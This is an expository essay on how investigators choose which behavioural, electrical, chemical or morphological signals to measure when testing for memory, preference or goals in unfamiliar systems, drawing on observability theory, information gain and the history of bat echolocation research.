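# Choosing which signals to probe in an unfamiliar mind: behavioural, electrical, chemical and morphological channels

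## What a channel is and why the choice matters

Researchers now look for memory, preference and goal-seeking in systems very different from the animals psychologists usually study, including single cells, regenerating tissue and computer programs. They must first decide what to measure. An investigator might want to know whether a flatworm, a patch of living frog skin or a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) remembers, prefers or pursues anything. For the worm alone, she could film it, record voltages from it, analyse the molecules in its cells or map its anatomy. Each of these is a project in itself, so she can do only some of them, and she has to choose before she knows which signals, if any, carry evidence of what she is looking for.

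A *state* is an inner condition that affects what a system does later, such as a memory, a preference or a goal. A *channel* is a kind of signal through which an investigator can read the system's states, change them, or both. *Reading* means measuring the signal, and *writing* means setting it to a chosen value. An investigator can often do one without the other. For example, filming the worm's movements may reveal a preference without altering it. Adding a drug to the water may change that preference but not show what it was before.

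The channels in living things fall into four broad families: behaviour, electrical activity, chemistry and bodily form. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, by the Tufts University biologist Michael Levin (2022), describes tadpoles that researchers built with eyes on their tails instead of their heads. The tadpoles could still learn visual tasks, which researchers could find out only by observing their behaviour. Electrical activity is not confined to nerves, since every cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Head and tail cells of the flatworm *Dugesia japonica* have different voltages, and Scientific American reports that switching the voltages and cutting off the tail produces a worm with a second head. The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* responds to a chemical signal, steering by the concentration of a small molecule called cyclic AMP. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*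 (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) describes how the cell pushes out a protrusion about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds as it crawls through the chemical field. Anyone who controls the field can therefore influence where the cell goes. Bodily form can also be informative. A salamander that loses part of a leg regrows what is missing and then stops, wherever the cut was made, and the point at which growth stops is evidence of what the cells were building towards.

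The language model's channels are its input text, its output text and the numbers the program computes in between, since it has no tissue to sample.

A bad choice of channel often produces a false negative. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) cites the case of Kate Allatt. Locked-in syndrome had left her conscious but almost wholly paralysed, and those around her thought she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking.

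We can say that a system has a mind to the extent that memories, preferences or goals usefully explain its behaviour. This definition is loose enough to cover a patient, a worm and a program, and it leaves open whether the system feels anything. Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, point out that no method measures experience directly, even in people. Researchers infer it from speech, movement, or brain images that they have matched with what people report. Levin speculates that consciousness comes in degrees and may extend well beyond brains, but he doubts that anyone can establish much about it from the outside.

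### Finding a system's place by experiment

The working definition depends on the word "usefully", and Levin's framework is an attempt to make usefulness testable. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals whenever this helps to predict it. Levin then asks, as an engineer would, what the most efficient way is to get the system to do something else. He calls the range of answers an axis of *persuadability*.

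A mechanical clock sits at one end. Nobody can reward a clock or argue with it, so changing how it runs requires understanding its works in some detail and altering them. A thermostat has a setpoint, and a person who can find and reset it doesn't need to know how the heating system will reach the new temperature. With an animal that learns, the trainer doesn't need to know even the setpoint, because the animal revises its own goals in response to rewards and punishments. At the other end are human beings, whose plans and values a good argument can overturn.

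Levin's ordering matters for the choice of channels because the further along it a system is, the fewer of its internal signals the investigator has to control. The investigator needs access to a clock's gears, to a single variable in a thermostat, and only to an animal's senses and appetite. Levin does not mean the ordering as a ladder of evolutionary progress.

Levin gives the example of a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Someone working from the bottom up would have to tap into individual neurons, decode the visual input, classify the video correctly and then drive other neurons so that the bird walks to a button and presses it. Levin thinks this may be possible one day, though not in our lifetimes. The alternative is to train the pigeon. People have trained animals for millennia without any idea of what went on in their heads, because a learning animal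 does most of the computation itself.

A system's place on the axis is therefore an experimental result. The investigator treats the system in different ways and compares how much prediction and control each yields with the effort and knowledge it requires. A thermos ends up low on the axis because no theory of what it knows improves on thermodynamics, either for explaining the flask or for building a better one. Newton's laws, however, are not enough to predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will run. Levin's more adventurous example is the gene regulatory network, a set of genes that switch one another on and off. When researchers stimulate the nodes of simulated networks in the right sequence, the networks show associative learning of the kind Pavlov found in dogs, although biologists usually assume that they can change such a network only by altering its parts. This result comes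 from models, but it gives a reason to try the same training on cells.

The pigeon example also shows a limit of the approach. Successful training establishes that the bird can form the memory, that sight and food are good channels for writing it, and that button-pressing is a good channel for reading it. But the training doesn't show where in the bird the memory is stored, so anyone who wanted to erase or copy that one memory would still have to find whatever physically carries it.

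An estimate of this kind depends on who makes it, because an investigator who lacks the right method or watches the wrong signal will underestimate the system. On the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, Levin writes, "Cognitive claims are just engineering protocol claims." Calling a tissue goal-directed, in other words, means telling other people which methods work on it. Levin's example is the frog embryo, whose tissues seem more or less capable depending on the channel used to address them. Biologists who prompt the tissues with the gene *Pax6* find that only a region at the front can form an eye, while those who change the cells' voltage find that almost any tissue can, including gut and tail.

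### One task, many interfaces

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo reached a similar point through the theory of intelligence testing. They split a test into a task, which stays the same for every subject, and an interface, which has to suit the subject. For example, if the task is adding two small numbers, numerals on a screen, bursts of sound and puffs of a chemical would all be interfaces to it.

A subject's score can depend on the interface used to test it. One exercise, for example, can be presented as either a string of characters or a picture. Both contain the same information, and converting one into the other takes very little computation, yet people typically do far better with the picture. The timing of a test also matters. The chimpanzee Ayumu can take in the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to place even one in that time.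 Plants respond so slowly that a test at an animal's pace could miss their responses altogether.

They consider an interface fair if it neither adds information about the task nor hides any. Giving away part of the solution inflates the subject's score, and leaving out something the subject needs lowers it. They suggest a mathematical version of this condition, in which the interface is a bijection, a one-to-one translation that can be reversed. They also recognise that this is not quite enough, because translation can itself take work. An encrypted exam paper, for example, contains all the questions, but a student would have to decrypt it before answering them.

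Since a subject may fail through a poor interface alone, they define its true score as the best it could achieve under any configuration of timing and resolution:

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [ the limit, as τ → ∞, of Υ(π, M, θ, τ) ]

Here π is the subject, M is the family of tasks, θ is one configuration from the set Θ, and τ is how long the test runs. Υ is the score the subject gets under that single configuration. Nobody can run every configuration forever, so a real test has to search. The tester picks a task, a configuration and a length of time, records the result, and uses it to choose the next combination. A low score at any step could mean that the task is too hard or that the configuration is wrong, and the tester has to guess which to change.

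The procedure tends to underestimate the subject's ability, since some untried configuration might always have done better. It can also overestimate it, because during a long search the tester may teach the subject the ability she meant to measure. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that this second problem can disappear for artificial agents that the tester can reset before each attempt, but a worm can't be reset.

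A fair interface does not make a test valid. When researchers gave people and some simple learning programs the same exercises through different interfaces, the people did not clearly outperform the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype test was not measuring intelligence properly.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo treat the maximum as a definite quantity, which testers approach from below and can never be sure they have reached. Levin holds that a system has no single correct level of cognition apart from what some observer can do with it. This matters when two laboratories disagree about a tissue. If there is a maximum, both can be right about their own tests, and the higher score is closer to the truth, provided that the interface was fair and the subject untrained. On Levin's view, the laboratories have found two different relationships with the tissue, and the better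 one allows more prediction and control for less effort.

The less an investigator knows about her subject, the more she has to search. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that she may not know the right timing and resolution, the medium through which the subject communicates, what it finds rewarding, or even where it is. She can at least start with food as a reward for the flatworm, but she has no obvious reward to offer the patch of frog skin, and she may not know whether the agent, if there is one, is a single cell or the whole patch.

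### Whether the words explain anything

Many biologists would object to looking for a mind in skin or an amoeba at all. Morgan's canon, a rule the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out in the 1890s, forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one will do. Skin and amoebae seem to be clear cases for the rule. People already see intentions everywhere, and they are likely to see more when they use words like "goal" and "memory".

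*Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) goes further. It addresses the view that all organisms, with or without nervous systems, have "agency", a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity. Proponents have claimed that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, a claim DiFrisco and Gawne find theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. DiFrisco told the magazine Quanta, in *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), that words such as "agency" get their meaning from talk about human beliefs and deliberation. Natural selection already explains why organisms do things that help them survive, DiFrisco argued, and the added claim that they devise their own goals is untestable unless they can report their mental states. On this view, explaining what an organism did by its agency is circular, much like eighteenth-century explanations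 that invoked a "vital force". In the same article, the philosopher Samir Okasha objected more mildly that "agency" is often just a grander name for plasticity, the well-known ability of organisms to respond in different ways.

Other critics focus on particular words, such as "cognition". Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise the philosopher Fred Adams, who holds that real cognition requires representations: inner states that are about something, present it under one aspect rather than another, and can be mistaken. A cell that adjusts to its surroundings may have no such states. Chis-Ciure and Levin also cite a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues, which found that reports of associative learning in single-celled organisms have clear limits and do not all replicate. This second objection is more damaging in practice because it concerns whether the effects exist rather than what to call them.

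Levin replies that Morgan's canon guards against the mistake of attributing hopes to a thermostat, but not against the mistake of spending a career rewiring a system that could have been trained. He adds that finding a mechanism does not refute a goal, since every goal has a physical basis. This somewhat weakens DiFrisco and Gawne's critique as it applies to him, since he does not hold that agency is independent of mechanism. The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, says their target is broad but agrees that such bold claims would need strong proof.

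The charge of circularity is harder to answer, and a good answer depends on channels. "The tissue regrew a head because its goal was a head" explains nothing if the regrown head is the only evidence of the goal. But if an investigator finds a signal that carries the setpoint, sets it to a new value, and sees the tissue work towards the new outcome from several starting points, she has evidence of the goal that is independent of the result it explains. The claim could also have failed this test. Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that flatworms meet this standard, and part of Adams's, because a voltage pattern in an intact worm can specify a different number of heads from the number the worm has. The experiment does not settle whether "goal" is a better word than "control variable".

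Levin's reply leaves a problem of degree. He is willing to grant even a bowling ball a minimal goal, because an engineer can rely on it to roll downhill unattended. If nothing scores zero, the word "goal" separates nothing from anything else until somebody can say how much of it a system has. Quanta Magazine found no agreed way to do that. Chis-Ciure and Levin offer a candidate, which they call search efficiency:

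K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

τ_blind is the average amount of a resource, such as energy, needed to reach a goal by random moves, and τ_agent is the average amount the organism uses. A K of 0 means that the organism does no better than chance, and each further unit means it needs ten times less of the resource. K has been applied to the amoeba and to flatworms whose heads burst in a barium solution and are replaced by new heads that tolerate barium. In models of these cases, the organisms need from about two hundred to a sextillion times less than random moves would, which puts K between roughly 2.3 and 21.

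Organisms unsurprisingly beat blind search, but Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that it is still useful to put a number on their advantage, because a number, unlike a metaphor, allows comparison between species and can turn out to be wrong. They concede that K does not amount to cognition in Adams's sense, and that comparison with an unfairly handicapped random searcher would exaggerate the organism's intelligence. To calculate K, an investigator must first list the states the system can occupy, the moves open to it and the states that count as success. If the system is unfamiliar, the investigator may list the wrong variables and get a precise answer about a problem the system is not solving.

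Levin's strongest evidence for his vocabulary of goals is that it led his laboratory to experiments that rival views had not prompted. This is some support, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from the vocabulary and how much came from the laboratory's methods for changing cell voltage. A better test would give two teams the same tissue and budget, have one work from a model of goals and the other from a model of mechanisms, and compare what each could predict and control. Even if the goals team clearly won, an investigator would still need advice on what to measure first. She can learn how persuadable a system is only by intervening, and she has to choose a channel before she can intervene.

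## How to rank channels before the first experiment

Engineers and statisticians can both choose measurements before taking any. An engineer can check whether a system's full state could be worked out from a given signal, and a statistician can estimate how much they are likely to learn from a reading for the resources it takes. Both calculations require a description of how the system works. An investigator facing an unfamiliar system doesn't have one, so she has to use rougher guides.

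### Whether a signal can reveal the state

A system is *observable* from a signal if a record of that signal over time is enough to work out the system's full state. Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea in 1960 for linear systems, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x is the state, a list of n numbers. The matrix A is a table of weights that turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. C describes what the instrument picks up, and y is the reading. If the system starts in state x, the first reading is Cx, the second is CAx, the third is CA²x, and so on. Kalman's test is to stack C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix and find its rank, which is the largest number of rows you can choose so that none is a combination of the others. If the rank is n, the matrix has full rank and the readings determine the state. Lall's Stanford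 lecture notes, *Observability and state estimation*, show that if n successive noiseless readings leave the state ambiguous, further readings won't resolve it.

Take a body moving in a straight line at constant velocity. Its state is two numbers, position and velocity, and each second the velocity adds itself to the position:

A = [1 1; 0 1]

For a body moving at constant velocity, with position and velocity as its state and a time step of one second, A = [1 1; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows. An instrument that measures position has C = [1 0], which gives CA = [1 1]. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the matrix with rows C and CA has rank 2 and the body is observable. For example, a body that is at 3 metres and a second later at 5 metres must be moving at 2 metres per second. An instrument that measures velocity has C = [0 1], and CA is also [0 1]. The rank is therefore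 1 and the body is not observable, because a speedometer gives the same reading wherever the body started.

*6-State Kalman Filter*, a teaching demonstration from the US Air Force Academy's ECE department, shows the same thing with noisy sensors and with acceleration added to the state. With only position readings, the program's errors in position, velocity and acceleration stay bounded, but with only velocity readings, its uncertainty about position grows without limit, however good the sensor is.

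A channel can pass the rank test and still not be enough to recover the state in practice. Pickard, Stansbury and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sensor Selection for Biomarker Discovery*, examined a model of DNA replication in fission yeast that has 13 variables, 12 for gene expression and one for cell mass. In theory, tracking any one of the genes reveals the other 12 variables. But when they computed the stacked matrix at a thousand randomly chosen states, they found that with a single sensor it was always so close to losing rank that the state would be unrecoverable in practice. They then added sensors one at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most, and needed five (four of the gene variables and the cell mass) to recover the full state.

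A graded measure is therefore more useful than a pass or a fail. *Structural, dynamical and symbolic observability* (Aguirre, Portes and Letellier, 2018) describes one that compares how well the readings determine the state in the worst-determined direction with how well they do so in the best-determined one. It runs from 0, for a system that is not observable, towards 1. For the Rössler system, three equations that produce chaotic motion, the paper reports 0.133 for y, 0.022 for x and 0.006 for z, so if only one sensor is available, it should measure y.

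How well a signal reveals the state also depends on what the system is doing at the time. *Luenberger observers for two-gene regulatory networks with sigmoidal regulation* (2026) analyses two genes that regulate each other along an S-shaped curve. Measuring one gene's product reveals the level of the other only through the slope of that curve. The slope is never exactly zero, so the rank test passes everywhere, but far from the curve's midpoint the slope is too small to be useful. Pickard and colleagues found a similar dependence in a simple oscillator, whose single sensor revealed about a thousand times more when the system was cycling than when it had settled down. By analogy, the same marker may reveal less about a dormant cell than about a dividing one.

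### What a reading is worth

Observability takes no account of price, or of what the investigator already believes. *Expected information gain* deals with the second of these. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a way to compare experiments whose only purpose is to learn something, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

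H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible states, and p is the probability of each. The expected gain from a channel is the uncertainty before the reading minus the uncertainty that will remain after it, averaged over the readings that might come up:

EIG = H(state) − average of H(state, given the reading)

Dividing by cost gives a score for ranking channels. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) scores proposed experiments this way and gives zero to any that would exceed the budget.

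Suppose a flatworm is equally likely to remember or not remember where its food was, so the investigator starts with one bit of uncertainty. Watching the worm's behaviour gives the right answer 60% of the time and costs one unit, while an electrical recording gives the right answer 90% of the time and costs five. In the last row of the table, the investigator is not sure the electrical signal has anything to do with the memory.

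| Reading | Chance of a right answer | Uncertainty left (bits) | Expected gain (bits) | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 60% | 0.971 | 0.029 | 1 | 0.029 |
| Electrical, certain to carry the state | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 5 | 0.106 |
| Electrical, 30% likely to carry the state | 62% | 0.958 | 0.042 | 5 | 0.008 |

The recording is well worth making if it works. An answer that is right 90% of the time gives about 18 times as much information as one that is right 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. To match a single recording, the experimenter would have to watch the worm about forty times and take a majority vote, assuming the worm's errors are independent.

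Ranking channels by ratio is not quite the same as finding the best use of a fixed budget. *Multifidelity sensor placement in Bayesian state estimation problems* (2026) treats the choice between cheap, noisy sensors and expensive, accurate ones as a version of the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable combination of items that fits in a limited space. With nine units to spend, the investigator could buy one recording but not two, and would have four units left for behaviour.

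### Whether the channel is live

Now suppose she gives only a 30% chance that the electrical channel is *live*, meaning that it carries any information about the state. If it isn't live, the recording gives the right answer half the time by chance. Her chance of a right answer is then 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50%, or 62%, and the expected gain falls to 0.042 bits. At about 0.008 bits per unit of cost, the electrical channel ranks well below behaviour. It would rank first again only if she thought it at least 55% likely to be live.

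To find out whether the channel is live, she needs to record from worms whose state she already knows, such as some she has trained and some she hasn't. One more recording from a worm in an unknown state wouldn't help, because with the memory at even odds, a live channel and a dead one each return "yes" half the time. If nine out of ten recordings matched the known states, her 30% estimate that the channel is live would rise to about 94%, and each later recording would yield about 0.093 bits per unit, three times as much as watching the worm. If only five matched, she could drop the channel with little risk of discarding a live one.

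Ten such recordings cost 50 units, which would be far too much to diagnose one worm but cheap for diagnosing several hundred. A ranking that looks only one step ahead gives the recordings a score of zero, since she learns nothing from them about any worm whose memory she doesn't already know. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, call this kind of choice greedy, because it ignores how one experiment affects what she can learn from later ones. Newer methods score a whole series of experiments at once. A simpler remedy is to include whether the channel is live among the things she wants to learn. In either case, she should test an expensive, doubtful channel before using it to study the worm's memory.

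Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recommend a similar approach for testing an unknown agent, starting with tasks so easy that the subject may succeed by chance, collect a reward and start paying attention. The evaluator learns almost nothing about ability from these tasks, but she learns whether her signals are reaching the subject.

### Degeneracy

Even a live and accurate channel may fail to distinguish certain states, because many different inner arrangements can produce the same output. This *degeneracy* is common in living things, including crab neurons, and a toy example shows why it is hard to overcome.

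Suppose an animal may or may not be hungry and may or may not be alarmed, with all four combinations equally likely, so that the investigator starts with two bits of uncertainty. The animal stays still if it is neither, moves at speed 1 if it is only one of the two, and moves at speed 2 if it is both. Measuring its speed gains 1.5 bits on average. If the speed is 0 or 2, she knows both whether it is hungry and whether it is alarmed, but if the speed is 1, she can't tell which of the two it is. More readings can make her surer that the speed is 1, but they don't change the odds between hunger and alarm, because the ambiguity doesn't come from measurement error. As Lall says of linear systems in general, no processing can recover a state from signals that fit several states equally well.

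A second channel can separate the two. Suppose a chemical in the gut indicates hunger and nothing else. As a first measurement it would provide only 1 bit, so speed would rank above it. After the investigator has measured speed, the chemical would add half a bit on average, and measuring speed again would add nothing. Because the ranking changes with each reading, an investigator who ranked the channels only once and kept choosing the top one would waste most of her budget.

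She could also keep the same channel and change what she does to the animal. *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard definition for nonlinear systems: two states are indistinguishable only if they produce identical outputs under every permitted input. Feeding the animal is an input. If it then stops moving, it was hungry, and if it keeps moving, it was alarmed. She still measures only speed, but a hungry animal is no longer hungry after the test. This would not work in a purely linear system, because the effect of a known input can be subtracted from the output.

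### The model she does not have

These calculations all start from numbers that an investigator of an unfamiliar system doesn't have. Kalman's test needs A, the rule by which the system changes, and C, the rule by which the instrument responds to it. Expected information gain needs the probability of every reading in every state. The flatworm example came with figures of 60%, 90% and 30%, but for a patch of frog skin, nobody knows even what the states are.

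A wrong model can do more harm than no model. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line. If the model assumes the relationship is straight, the most informative measurements are always at the two extremes, so the method never samples the middle, where a curve would show. The data then appear to fit the model well even if the relationship is curved.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, try to guard against this by treating the choice as a game. The experimenter states how far from the truth her model might be, an imaginary opponent picks the worst possible world within that distance, and she chooses the experiment from which she would still learn the most. When the distance is small, this favours experiments whose value does not depend on fine details of the model. As the distance grows, the guaranteed gain shrinks.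 If she sets no limit, she has no grounds for ranking one channel above another, because the opponent can choose a world in which the readings are unrelated to the state, and the guaranteed gain is zero for every experiment.

A wiring diagram, which shows which variables influence which, is often easier to get than a full set of equations. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes how to draw one and read a candidate set of sensors off it. This narrows the search, but Haber, Molnar and Motter (2017), in *State observation and sensor selection for nonlinear networks*, found that such diagrams cannot show whether anyone could estimate the state in practice. One reason, given in Aguirre and colleagues' 2018 paper, is that identical oscillators joined in the same pattern can form an observable or an unobservable network, depending on which of their variables the links connect.

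### Rules of thumb

Rainforth and colleagues accept that heuristics can be better when nobody can build an accurate model. An investigator who knows only a little biology can use four such heuristics. None has a record of tested successes, so they are best used to set rough odds that a channel is live, like the 30% above, which experiments can then correct.

One way to rank channels is by how much energy the system spends on them. Living things have to keep using energy to stay organised, and a signal that takes a lot of energy to maintain probably does something useful for the organism. But that function may have nothing to do with memory or preference. In a heated house, for example, an investigator who followed the energy would study the furnace, which burns nearly all the fuel, rather than the thermostat, which uses almost no energy but holds the target temperature.

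Specialised receptors are a better guide, at least for writing. A cell that builds a receptor for a particular molecule very likely responds to that molecule, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo blame many past failures in testing animals on interfaces designed without considering the animals' own senses. Receptors are much less useful for choosing where to read. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention Scott Routley, a Canadian patient whom doctors had assumed to be in a vegetative state until brain scans showed him answering yes-or-no questions by imagining things. The scans worked as a channel even though humans have no organ for sending messages to a scanner. The rule also misses signals that act on cells in general without a dedicated receptor, and it can't be applied to receptors that nobody has yet described.

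The advice to look at several timescales has the best support, since a variable that is excellent at one timescale can be useless at another. Aguirre, Portes and Letellier (2017), in *Observability and Synchronization of Neuron Models*, studied a model neuron that fires in bursts, with two fast variables, one of them the membrane voltage, and a slow variable that governs the bursts. The slow variable gave the clearest picture of the chaotic pattern of bursts, but individual spikes were practically invisible in it. It ranked best on two of their three measures of observability and worst, by a factor of a hundred, on the third. The right variable to record depends on whether the state of interest shows up in the spikes or in the bursts.

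Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest starting with very fast exchanges and slowing down if the subject does badly, because a search in that direction reaches any workable speed in finite time. They also distinguish how long the subject sees the information from how long it has to answer, since either can be wrong on its own. If many timescales are searched, some will show a pattern by luck. A slow search also gives the system time to change, so the last readings may describe a different state from the first.

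The remaining rule is to consider what problems the system faces in its surroundings. An organism that lives where food comes and goes probably keeps track of food, which suggests both a state to look for and a stimulus to try. If the system's goals are obscure, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose watching its habits and seeing which changes it resists. The rule works well only for familiar problems. The flatworms that grow barium-tolerant heads are solving a problem they are unlikely ever to have faced in a pond, and a tadpole with eyes on its tail has no ancestors with that anatomy. For tissue in a dish, it is unclear whether the relevant surroundings are the dish or the body the tissue came from.

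### Traces that need no interpreter

All four rules assume some familiarity with the system. In *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, DeMarines (2026) proposes studying what minds leave behind, without first knowing how those minds work. The proposal comes from astrobiology, where researchers look for chemical evidence of life and for radio signals and other evidence of technology, but have no agreed way to look for anything in between. DeMarines calls this missing evidence *noosignatures*, structured traces that remain recognisable as products of a mind even if nobody can recover their meaning. Archaeologists already rely on such traces. They can recognise the Indus Valley script as the product of minds although nobody has deciphered it, and can identify a worked flint without any record of its maker.

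DeMarines would measure such traces with the *assembly index*, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from its basic parts. The index rests on the claim that objects above some threshold do not arise by chance, because building them requires something that retains earlier steps. DeMarines predicts that the index will rise from the oldest known stone tools, about 3.3 million years old, through the symmetrical hand axes of about 1.8 million years ago, to writing. Nobody has yet applied it systematically to human artefacts, and the measures for signals such as whale song are even less developed.

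Traces are attractive to someone choosing a channel because they are easy to collect and do not require the system to cooperate, or even to be alive. But the method still needs a theory of what mindless processes can produce, even though it doesn't need a theory of the mind in question. A trace has to stand out against what those processes produce. Stone tools can be compared with ordinary broken rock. There is no such background for a flatworm, because researchers developed the assembly index to detect life, and a worm's body is full of molecules that would score highly whether or not the worm remembers anything.

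Signals raise a similar difficulty. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest that a message from an unknown intelligence should be less regular than a pulsar and less random than background noise. But an efficiently compressed message looks random to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it. A trace of either kind also records something the system did in the past. It may be evidence that a mind was at work, which is a reason to keep looking, but an investigator can't use it to decide which signal to measure to find out what that mind prefers now.

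## How to test whether a signal carries a state

A channel may show plenty of activity that has nothing to do with a memory or a preference. Proteinoids, for example, are chains of amino acids that form under heat and assemble into microscopic spheres. The spheres are not alive, but together they produce bursts of voltage spikes that look much like a neuron's.

In *Mathematical formalisation of information processing and intelligence in proteinoid networks*, Adamatzky and Mougkogiannis (2026) distinguish activity, information and intelligence. Activity is any measurable change. Information requires a statistical link between events inside the system and events around it. Intelligence also requires memory, adaptation, task performance and robustness. The paper is theoretical and reports no new measurements. Its measure of information is mutual information, which is the same quantity as expected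 information gain, with the stimulus in place of the state.

Suppose a lamp is on half the time, and one cluster of spheres spikes just as strongly whether the lamp is on or off. Seeing the spikes doesn't change the odds that the lamp is on, so the signal carries no information about the lamp. A second cluster flickers faintly, nine times out of ten when the lamp is on and one time in ten when it is off. This signal carries about 0.53 bits of information about the lamp, although anyone choosing by eye would have recorded from the first cluster.

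An estimate from a short recording is rarely exactly zero, even when the true value is zero. Adamatzky and Mougkogiannis therefore want researchers to repeat such calculations with shuffled or substitute inputs. They also want the decoder to be simple, because a complex one might do the computing that researchers then attribute to the spheres.

### Five tests

Suppose the investigator has trained flatworms to look for food under a lamp and suspects that a certain voltage carries the memory. She can check this with five tests, ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

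She can start by checking whether the voltage varies reliably with the worms' history. If the voltage differs between trained and untrained worms, it contains information about training, but the worms may not use that information. The trained worms have probably also eaten more, which could change the voltage without any memory being involved.

The next test is whether the voltage predicts what a worm does later. If all the worms had the same training, and those with the strongest signal go to the lamp most often, differences in feeding or handling during training are a less likely explanation. But the voltage could predict the behaviour without causing it. Hunger might change a worm's voltage and separately make it search harder, or the signal might be the first stage of the movement, such as a muscle tensing.

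Blocking the signal gives the first direct evidence of cause. If the worm stops going to the lamp but otherwise moves and eats normally, the block disturbed something that this behaviour depends on. That may not be the signal, because the block may also have hurt the worm or damaged something nearby. If the worm keeps going to the lamp, the signal may still matter, because another channel may have taken over.

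She can then write the signal by giving untrained worms the voltage found in trained ones. If they head for the lamp, the voltage is enough to produce the behaviour under those conditions. But a strong current can make almost any muscle contract, and a drug that changes the voltage may affect behaviour in some other way. The result is more convincing if writing different voltage patterns produces different and appropriate behaviour, such as turning left for one and right for another, because a general jolt would be unlikely to do that.

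The remaining test is whether the system's own receivers respond to the signal at its natural strength. A pass shows that the system can detect the signal, though the receiver may not pass it on or may serve some other purpose. The investigator's instruments are a poor guide to whether a signal is too weak for the receivers to detect. Time magazine described how two researchers, Roeder and Treat, wired up the nerves of a moth's ear and played it bursts of sound imitating a hunting bat. The ear responded even when the bursts were too faint for microphones to detect.

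An investigator who only wants to read a state can stop once the signal predicts it. The brain scans that revealed Scott Routley's answers were useful whether or not any part of his brain responded to what the scanner measured. The investigator needs the blocking, writing and receiver tests if she wants to claim that the system itself uses the signal.

### How bats find their way in the dark

Biologists took about 150 years to run most of these tests on one signal. According to History of Information's *Lazaro Spallanzani Discovers Echolocation or Biosonar*, the Italian physiologist Lazzaro Spallanzani was keeping a captive owl in 1793 when he noticed that it crashed into the walls if his candle went out. Bats didn't crash in the dark, so he removed their senses one at a time to find out which one they were using.

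Spallanzani began with sight. *Vespertilio*, an old encyclopaedia entry on the experiments, reports that bats stopped flying when he put close-fitting hoods over their heads. A very thin hood had the same effect, so he attributed it to the constraint rather than the loss of light. He then covered their eyes with gum or leather, and finally blinded them. They still flew perfectly well, and the University of Bristol's *The Discovery of Biosonar* adds that blinded bats came back from a night's hunting full of insects. To test touch, he coated bats in varnish and flour paste. They still flew skilfully, and he suspected that they had a sense humans lack.

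In *Experiments on bats deprived of sight* (1798), the Genevan surgeon Louis Jurine described testing the role of bats' ears in flight. Blinded bats flew between willow twigs six inches apart without touching them, but a bat with turpentine and wax in its ears flew very badly. A horseshoe bat with blocked ears and working eyes flew tolerably, and it hit the ceiling and the twigs only after Jurine had blinded it as well. Jurine also pierced a bat's eardrum. That bat dropped when he threw it into the air and died the next morning, so its failure to fly is weak evidence about whether bats navigate by hearing.

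Spallanzani worried that the wax itself was distressing the bats. According to the University of Bristol, he made plugs with tiny brass tubes running through them so that he could compare plugged bats that could hear with plugged bats that could not. This was an early *sham control*, a run of the whole test with only the factor under study left out. The results suggested that the bats relied on hearing.

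Neither man could say what the bats were hearing, since people in the same room heard nothing. The French naturalist Georges Cuvier insisted, without evidence, that bats used touch, and his view prevailed for over a century. The bat researcher Alan Grinnell describes what followed in *Foundational discoveries of behavioral skills* (2018). Small obstacles reflect very little low-pitched sound, so in 1920 Hartridge suggested that bats might use ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for humans to hear.

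Donald Griffin, then a student at Harvard, had not read Hartridge's paper when he took some bats to the physicist George W. Pierce, who had built a detector for insect ultrasound. The caged bats produced ultrasound constantly, and the two men checked that the noise was not claws scratching on the mesh. When the bats flew, however, the detector picked up almost nothing. Pierce and Griffin therefore reported in 1938 only that bats produce ultrasound. According to Gross (2005), in *Donald R. Griffin*, they suggested that its purpose might be social. They had chosen the right channel and instrument but got a false negative because the cries and the detector were both directional. Griffin (1998) explained in an autobiographical essay, also called *Donald R. Griffin*, that the detector had to point straight at an approaching bat.

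Griffin and a fellow student, Robert Galambos, then hung a row of wires across a room and counted how often bats hit them. *Blind Flying*, a newspaper report from 1941, puts the hit rate at 36.5%, and blindfolds did not change it. Plugging the bats' ears impaired them. Griffin and Galambos also tied bats' mouths shut and sealed them with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. These bats could hear normally, but Grinnell writes that they were completely disoriented until the seal cracked, even slightly. The crack worked much like Spallanzani's brass tubes, because it let sound out while the mouth stayed tied and coated.

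Plugging a bat's ears disorients it, and so does sealing its mouth. Either result alone could have another explanation, since ear plugs might upset the bat's balance and a sealed mouth might interfere with its breathing. But both results are expected if bats navigate by the echoes of their own cries. Griffin and Galambos also compared each bat's cries as it approached wires with whether it hit them, which tests whether the cries predict collisions.

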